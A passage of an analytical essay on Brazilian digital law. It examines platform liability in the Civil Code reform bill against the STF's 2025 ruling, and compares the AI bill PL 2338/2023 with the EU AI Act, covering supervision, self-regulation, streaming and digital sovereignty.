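*A Responsabilidade Civil na Reforma do Código Civil Brasileiro*, a presentation by Carrijo, another member of the commission, quotes several of the articles. Platforms would have to show that they take care to limit illegal content while respecting free expression, and would have to offer a complaints channel in the user's language. Under Article 2.027-V, a platform notified electronically of potentially unlawful content would have to take the steps needed to make unlawful content unavailable. The bill would also repeal Article 19.

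The draft would require the largest platforms to assess four kinds of systemic risk every year: the spread of illegal content, and effects on personality rights, on elections and civic debate, and on public health and safety. This duty, like the DSA's, fits Campos's theory well. But Costa and Dâmaso (2025), in *Riscos sistêmicos e regulação das plataformas digitais no Anteprojeto de Reforma*, argue that the draft reads like a summary of the DSA without the detail needed to make it work. They also object that it does not define illegal content.

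Campos and his co-authors had made much the same objection to a version of the fake news bill in 2023. The Civil Code offers a better answer to it, because its general rules already define unlawful acts, and the reform would broaden that definition to cover any violation of a right. Judges can start from that definition, but it is much less help to a moderator dealing with a disputed accusation.

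### A defamatory post and a paid advertisement

Suppose someone posts a false claim that a dentist steals from patients, then pays to run the same claim as an advertisement. The dentist notifies the platform, which leaves both the post and the advertisement online.

| Rules | Ordinary post | Paid advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 19 | The platform is liable only if it disobeys a court order. | The same rule applies. |
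| STF ruling of 2025 | The court-order rule still applies because this is an offence against honour. | The court probably presumes liability, even without a notice, unless the platform proves diligent and timely action. |
| PL 4/2025 | The platform must act after an electronic notice. | Article 2.027-V applies the same notice rule. |

Two of the STF's rules overlap in the dentist's case. One keeps offences against honour under the court-order rule, while the other presumes liability for unlawful advertisements. In WILMap's summary, the advertising rule has no exception for defamation, so it most likely applies here. A platform could still argue that a judge should first decide whether the claim is defamatory. Since the 2026 clarification, the presumption is one of fault, and the platform can rebut it.

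The Civil Code bill is stricter than the STF on ordinary posts. The dentist would no longer need a court order, and Article 2.027-V contains no defence for reasonable doubt. A company that could not check the accusation might delete it to be safe, even if it were true. Campos's claim that companies would nearly accept this solution is therefore hard to reconcile with the bill's treatment of defamation.

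The bill could be more lenient than the STF on the advertisement, because Article 2.027-V has no presumption against the platform. However, Article 2.027-N would make providers liable "objectively", which in Brazilian law means without fault, for damage caused by their acts and activities. Carlos Affonso de Souza, a law professor and director of ITS Rio, asked at the hearing whether the drafters meant to rule out fault-based liability in digital law. If they did, the dentist could argue that selling the advertisement was the platform's own activity. But the STF said expressly that its own rules did not create strict liability.

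Souza warned that repealing Article 19 would go against the STF's decision and create legal uncertainty. Part of the conflict arose because the bill reached the Senate in February 2025, before the ruling. Congress is free to propose a different rule, and the STF asked for new legislation. But by October the drafters knew that the court had kept the court-order rule for defamation, and Campos defended their version without discussing how it differed from the ruling on this point.

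### The dispute over a separate book

Souza also questioned whether digital law should have its own book. He suggested that a separate book could imply that technology needs rules cut off from the Code's general principles. He proposed that the drafters could instead put electronic contracts under contracts and digital assets under property. He said the bill already shows the risk of separation because it regulates digital inheritance differently in two places.

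Campos had addressed this criticism earlier in the hearing. He accepted that digital technology affects every area of civil law, but argued that some subjects exist only because of it. His examples were electronic signatures, the removal of links from search results, and "neurorights", which protect people's brain data. He said such rules would disappear from view if they were scattered around the Code. He added that people use digital law many times a day but inheritance law perhaps once or twice in their lives.

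The argument about new subjects has some force, though it doesn't explain why digital inheritance needs separate treatment. The argument from frequency is weak, because an activity can be common, as riding buses is, without needing its own book of the Civil Code.

Souza's technical objections are harder to dismiss. One article names WhatsApp and Skype, although Skype has shut down. Another identifies the largest platforms by their number of users, and he thought the threshold belonged in a regulation, which the government could update more easily. The article on removing search links is written for a form of search that short videos and AI-generated answers are gradually replacing.

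Campos described the book as an "open" codification, with general principles to guide more specific laws. That is consistent with proceduralization, but naming Skype in a Civil Code is not. Porto told senators that the present Code had taken about 30 years to pass, so a mistake of this kind could last a long time.

Menna Barreto, an officer of the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, argues in *O Livro de Direito Digital na reforma do Código Civil* (January 2026) that the digital law book duplicates or contradicts existing laws and would bring more cases to court. She notes that almost 40% of it concerns electronic notarial acts. CGI.br points to similar conflicts in its *Nota pública sobre o Livro do Direito Civil Digital* and says that experts disagree on several of the book's concepts, including its approach to civil liability.

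Campos replied at the hearing that the book would give existing laws a common "backbone" without replacing them. He pointed to the ECA Digital, Brazil's 2025 law protecting children online, and said he had written an initial draft of it at Senator Alessandro Vieira's request. His reply is right about principles that help judges interpret specialised laws, but the bill would repeal Article 19.

His fellow drafters were more willing to discuss changes. Carlos Eduardo Pianovski considered the two sets of rules on digital contracts complementary but said their language could be made uniform. Flávio Tartuce, one of the commission's general rapporteurs, agreed with some of Souza's proposals and said the Senate could decide where to put the book, but neither he nor Pianovski resolved the conflict over defamation.

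PL 4/2025 has not become law. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4, de 2025* (2025) records that the temporary committee examining it had held 16 public hearings by mid-May 2026 and had received amendments numbered up to 893 by the end of June. Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo is the committee's rapporteur, and the Senate extended its term to 22 December 2026. The STF's rules remain in force unless Congress passes this bill or another law on platform liability.

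## Brazil's AI bill and digital sovereignty

The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is Brazil's main proposal for a general AI law. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by early December 2026. Campos has analysed an earlier Senate draft, which included self-regulatory bodies in the national system for supervising AI.

### From principles to detailed duties

In his chapter for Spiecker gen. Döhmann and colleagues, Campos describes Brazilian AI policy as almost a pendulum swing. It began with a national strategy and PL 21/2020, a bill consisting largely of principles, which the Chamber passed in September 2021. PL 2338/2023 moved towards detailed duties, and Campos says it was largely inspired by the AI Act and adopted many of its rules. The Senate's temporary committee on AI (CTIA) then wrote a substitute text, which he describes as an attempt at a middle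 ground.

A commission of jurists that the Senate created in February 2022 wrote the first version of PL 2338. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, which heard more than 50 experts and received 102 written contributions. Campos's biography lists his seat on the Civil Code commission but no role in the AI commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, who edited the 2025 volume with him, was the AI commission's rapporteur. She therefore had a stake in the bill when she and Beatriz Kira defended its originality in that volume.

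Mendes and Kira analyse the revised text that Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, presented in April 2024. Campos does not date the draft he discusses, but he was probably working from that text or a closely related version, because Article 40 creates the same supervisory system in both.

### A hiring tool under the two laws

Both the Brazilian draft and the AI Act ban some uses of AI, impose strict duties on high-risk uses and much lighter ones on the rest. Under the April 2024 draft, a company that wants to sell software that ranks job applicants would first have to assess the system's risk. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the company would also have to document how the system works, keep automatic records of its operation, test its reliability and take steps against discriminatory bias. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request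 human intervention.

The AI Act also lists recruitment as high-risk and imposes similar duties on the company. It exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as software that performs a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. Ranking software would therefore rarely be exempt. The Act would usually give the applicant a right to an explanation, but the right to human intervention comes from the GDPR and applies only to decisions made solely by automated means.

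The Brazilian draft has separate rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies use to build chatbots and other products. Developers would have to test for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before release, and document the risks they could not reduce. They would also have to register every foundation model in a government database. The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones.

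### Brazil's path and the Brussels model

Mendes and Kira argue that Brazil learned from the European debate while responding to problems of its own. They cite research that found 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black. They reject the idea that Brazil transplanted the EU's AI Act, and they doubt that the "Brussels effect" explains the bill. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses that term for the EU's ability to spread its rules through the size of its market, as companies adapt their worldwide business to EU law and other countries follow.

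Campos and his critics are partly arguing about different things. Campos makes a claim about the content of the jurists' bill, whereas Mendes and Kira mainly explain how ideas travelled from Europe to Brazil, and they examine the later text. A country can learn from a foreign law and still copy much of it, so the provisions themselves give a better idea of how much Brazil copied.

| Subject | AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Senate draft of April 2024 |
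|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Harmful manipulation, social scoring and some crime prediction; military systems fall outside the Act | Similar bans, plus autonomous weapons |
| High-risk list | The European Commission can amend it | The national supervisory system can amend it |
| Rights of affected people | Explanation of certain decisions and complaints to an authority | Information, privacy and correction of bias; for high-risk systems, also explanation, contestation and human supervision |
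| Supervision | National authorities, with an EU office for general-purpose models | Sector regulators, with a central coordinator |
| Copyright | Model providers summarise their training content and respect opt-outs | Providers disclose the protected works they used; owners can usually opt out |

Campos has the stronger argument on risk categories and company duties. Mendes and Kira present the Brazilian bill's adjustable high-risk list as more flexible than the European approach, but the AI Act's list is adjustable too. They also call the bill's copyright rules unique, although disclosure and opt-outs both have European counterparts. The newer idea is a supervised experiment, or "regulatory sandbox", to test ways of paying artists whose work trains AI systems.

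The chapter on individual rights is much stronger evidence for Mendes and Kira. The AI Act mainly places duties on companies, while the Brazilian draft gives affected people rights they can assert against them. Some of these rights, including the right to request a review of automated decisions, already exist in the LGPD, so the drafters were building on Brazilian law. The supervisory system is also distinctive, though less so than Mendes and Kira suggest, because the AI Act also relies on existing authorities in some sectors, such as finance.

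Facial recognition fits their argument poorly. It was one of the domestic problems that set Brazil apart, yet the draft did not ban police use outright. The draft left continuous remote identification in public places to a specific federal law, which is fairly close to the European approach of a ban with exceptions. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a network of digital rights groups, and several partner organisations asked senators for stricter rules on facial recognition in public security. They also called the provisions on autonomous weapons surprisingly permissive. The draft banned developing such weapons but exempted systems developed and used only for national defence, which could remove much of the ban's effect.

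On balance, Brazil took the basic structure from Europe and added stronger individual rights and a different supervisory system. Campos fairly describes the jurists' bill as "largely inspired by the AI Act", but that would be a poor summary of the later substitute, as he recognises when he calls it a middle ground.

### Campos on the compromise draft

Campos is most interested in who would supervise AI. Article 40 of the draft created the National System for Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA), whose members included self-regulatory bodies and accredited certification bodies. He takes this as a sign that companies would help write ethical, security and technical standards, and that certifiers would check compliance. He compares the arrangement to the GDPR's certification system.

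Under Article 41, the authority that would coordinate the SIA could work with other regulators to issue binding rules on transparency, impact assessments, the certification of high-risk systems and the reporting of serious incidents. It could also issue non-binding guidelines and sign agreements with other SIA members to coordinate their work.

Campos gives too little attention to one clause of Article 41. By his account, the authority would have full power to make rules and impose penalties in sectors with no specific regulator "or accredited self-regulatory organization". Read literally, this would let makers of hiring software keep the authority's full powers out of their sector by setting up an accredited body. Campos says the clause ensures comprehensive regulation, but it would let a private body replace the public regulator that, under his own theory, must supervise it.

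Article 43 would have reduced this danger. The authority could conduct audits, order independent ones and accredit the institutions that carried them out. It would also promote codes of conduct, negotiate settlements over irregularities and receive anonymous complaints. Campos argues that audits would keep codes from becoming formalities. Audits would also give the authority information that companies might prefer to withhold, so Article 43 fits his argument about knowledge better than any other part of the draft.

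However, it depends on an authority whose staff can understand an audit. The rapporteur suggested the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, as coordinator. Mendes and Kira support this choice because of the ANPD's experience in protecting individual rights, but they say it would need significant investment in its capacity and autonomy. Campos does not discuss the authority's resources in his account of the draft. He also does not mention criteria for accrediting self-regulatory bodies, though he had blamed a lack of criteria for companies' reluctance to use the LGPD's rules on good practice.

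Article 44 would require the authority to hold a public consultation before issuing any rule. Campos values this for transparency and democratic participation. Outsiders with enough time and expertise could use the consultation to challenge what companies told the regulator. As Campos describes it, the article covers only the authority's own rules, so industry codes written by private bodies could escape the requirement.

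### What the Senate passed

Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after party groups reached an agreement in the committee and senators proposed nearly 200 amendments. It also reported that the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta had resisted the bill, and it criticised pressure to remove the SIA's power to add new uses to the high-risk list. That power matters for Campos's theory because a regulator that cannot change the list can do little with what it learns.

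The clause on sectors without a regulator seems to have changed by the time of the vote. In the wording that Brasil de Fato quotes, the system has full powers wherever no sector regulator exists, with no exception for self-regulatory organisations. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) describes the authority's role the same way in a technical note from November. If the Senate did drop the exception, it brought the bill closer to regulated self-regulation, since an industry body could still write rules but could no longer take the public authority's place.

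The division of labour between regulators remained in place. In May 2024, ANPD (2024) had endorsed a hybrid system in which bodies such as the central bank and the telecommunications agency would keep regulating their own fields under a coordinating authority. Data Privacy Brasil considers issuing general rules a priority for the coordinator and proposes a shared regulatory agenda, joint decisions and a procedure for resolving conflicts between agencies. These are sensible additions, because a bank's credit-scoring system could concern the central bank, the data protection authority and the consumer agencies at once.

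The bans also remained in Article 13. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) says they cover systems so harmful to fundamental rights that their possible benefits cannot justify their use.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025) lists Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and schedules hearings from June to September 2025. Canziani had been the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020, so the pendulum Campos describes could still swing partway back towards principles.

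Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said the vote also depended on talks with the Senate, which would have to consider any changes. At a forum in Lisbon that month, Ribeiro called for a "living law" on AI, according to *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (PB Agora, 2026). The phrase would fit Campos's view that law should keep producing knowledge, but its practical significance will depend on who can update the rules and how.

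In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. A debate in August covered protection for journalism and copyright, according to Senado Notícias. On 1 October, the bill was still before the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber has not approved its own version, so the Senate's text remains the one to compare with Campos's draft.

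### Labels and codes in the AI Act

Campos is right that the AI Act does not include the voluntary label from the European Commission's White Paper, but the Act does provide for voluntary codes. Article 95 requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct, under which companies can apply some or all of the requirements for high-risk systems to their other systems. Companies can write these codes themselves or through associations. The article does not require an audit or offer a seal, so a company that joins gains little beyond whatever trust the code inspires.

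The codes of practice in Article 56 come closer to regulated self-regulation. They help providers of general-purpose models show that they meet duties the Act already imposes. Independent experts led the drafting of the first code, published in July 2025, with input from companies, researchers and civil society. Companies do not have to sign, but those that don't must show regulators another adequate way of complying. Signing therefore makes it easier to prove compliance with a binding law, an incentive that is missing from Campos's chapter.

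OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A voluntary code can therefore attract most leading companies and still miss an important one. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, so the code's first year is better evidence of companies' willingness to join than of any change in their conduct.

The Act's technical standards are a harder test of Campos's theory. European standards bodies, in which industry experts do much of the work, write the details of the high-risk requirements, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready. Private experts may well know more than the state, but a legislature that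 relies on them also has to plan for delay.

### Cloud infrastructure, streaming and sovereignty

"Digital sovereignty" usually means a country's ability to control the technology, data and infrastructure it depends on. Campos used the term in the title of a May 2025 talk on cloud computing. The published material for the talk does not define the term or propose anything, so it shows little beyond his interest in the subject.

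In his slides from the same month, *Regulação dos serviços de streaming e seus impactos no setor audiovisual*, Campos gives a more concrete example of dependence. He cites an estimate that North American works make up more than 70% of the main streaming platforms' catalogues. About 42% of Brazilians had access to streaming in 2023. He presents these figures alongside the constitutional aim of promoting national and regional culture and independent production. A 2011 law requires pay television to show and invest in Brazilian works, but Brazilian telecommunications law classifies streaming as a "value-added service", a separate category.

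The figures show that the supply of streaming content is concentrated, but not what Brazilians watch. Brazilian subscribers may spend much of their viewing time on local series even if most of the catalogue is American. Data on viewing and on investment in Brazilian productions would make a stronger case for regulation.

In his slides, Campos lists three foreign models. The EU's audiovisual directive requires on-demand services to offer a minimum share of European works. Canada's Online Streaming Act lets the regulator require streaming companies to contribute to Canadian content, and the United Kingdom's Media Act extends broadcasting-style rules to large streaming services. Campos ends by asking which path Brazil will follow, but does not choose one. The word "sovereignty" never appears in the slides, so treating them as his theory of it would read too much into them.

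The main argument against such measures is that they can raise costs without giving the country much control. A streaming company can meet a quota with cheap programmes that few people watch, and a data centre in Brazil can still depend on foreign chips, software and owners. Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that Ribeiro asked for priority for a bill to encourage investment in data centres, but ruled out putting the incentives in the AI bill. More computing capacity in Brazil could bring jobs and faster services, and would probably make it easier for courts to reach the equipment. However, foreign suppliers would keep much of their power.

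Lawmakers have tried to limit that power more directly through competition law. Vilanova (2026) reported in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that in early December 2026 the Chamber passed a separate bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products and sent it to the Senate.

Dependence on foreign suppliers also raises a problem for regulated self-regulation that Campos does not address in these talks. If a few foreign companies hold most of the knowledge about cloud services or AI models, asking them to write the detailed rules could deepen Brazil's dependence on them. Brazilian auditors with access to the companies' systems would help, as would a public authority able to question what the companies report. Article 43 of the draft he analysed partly provided for both.
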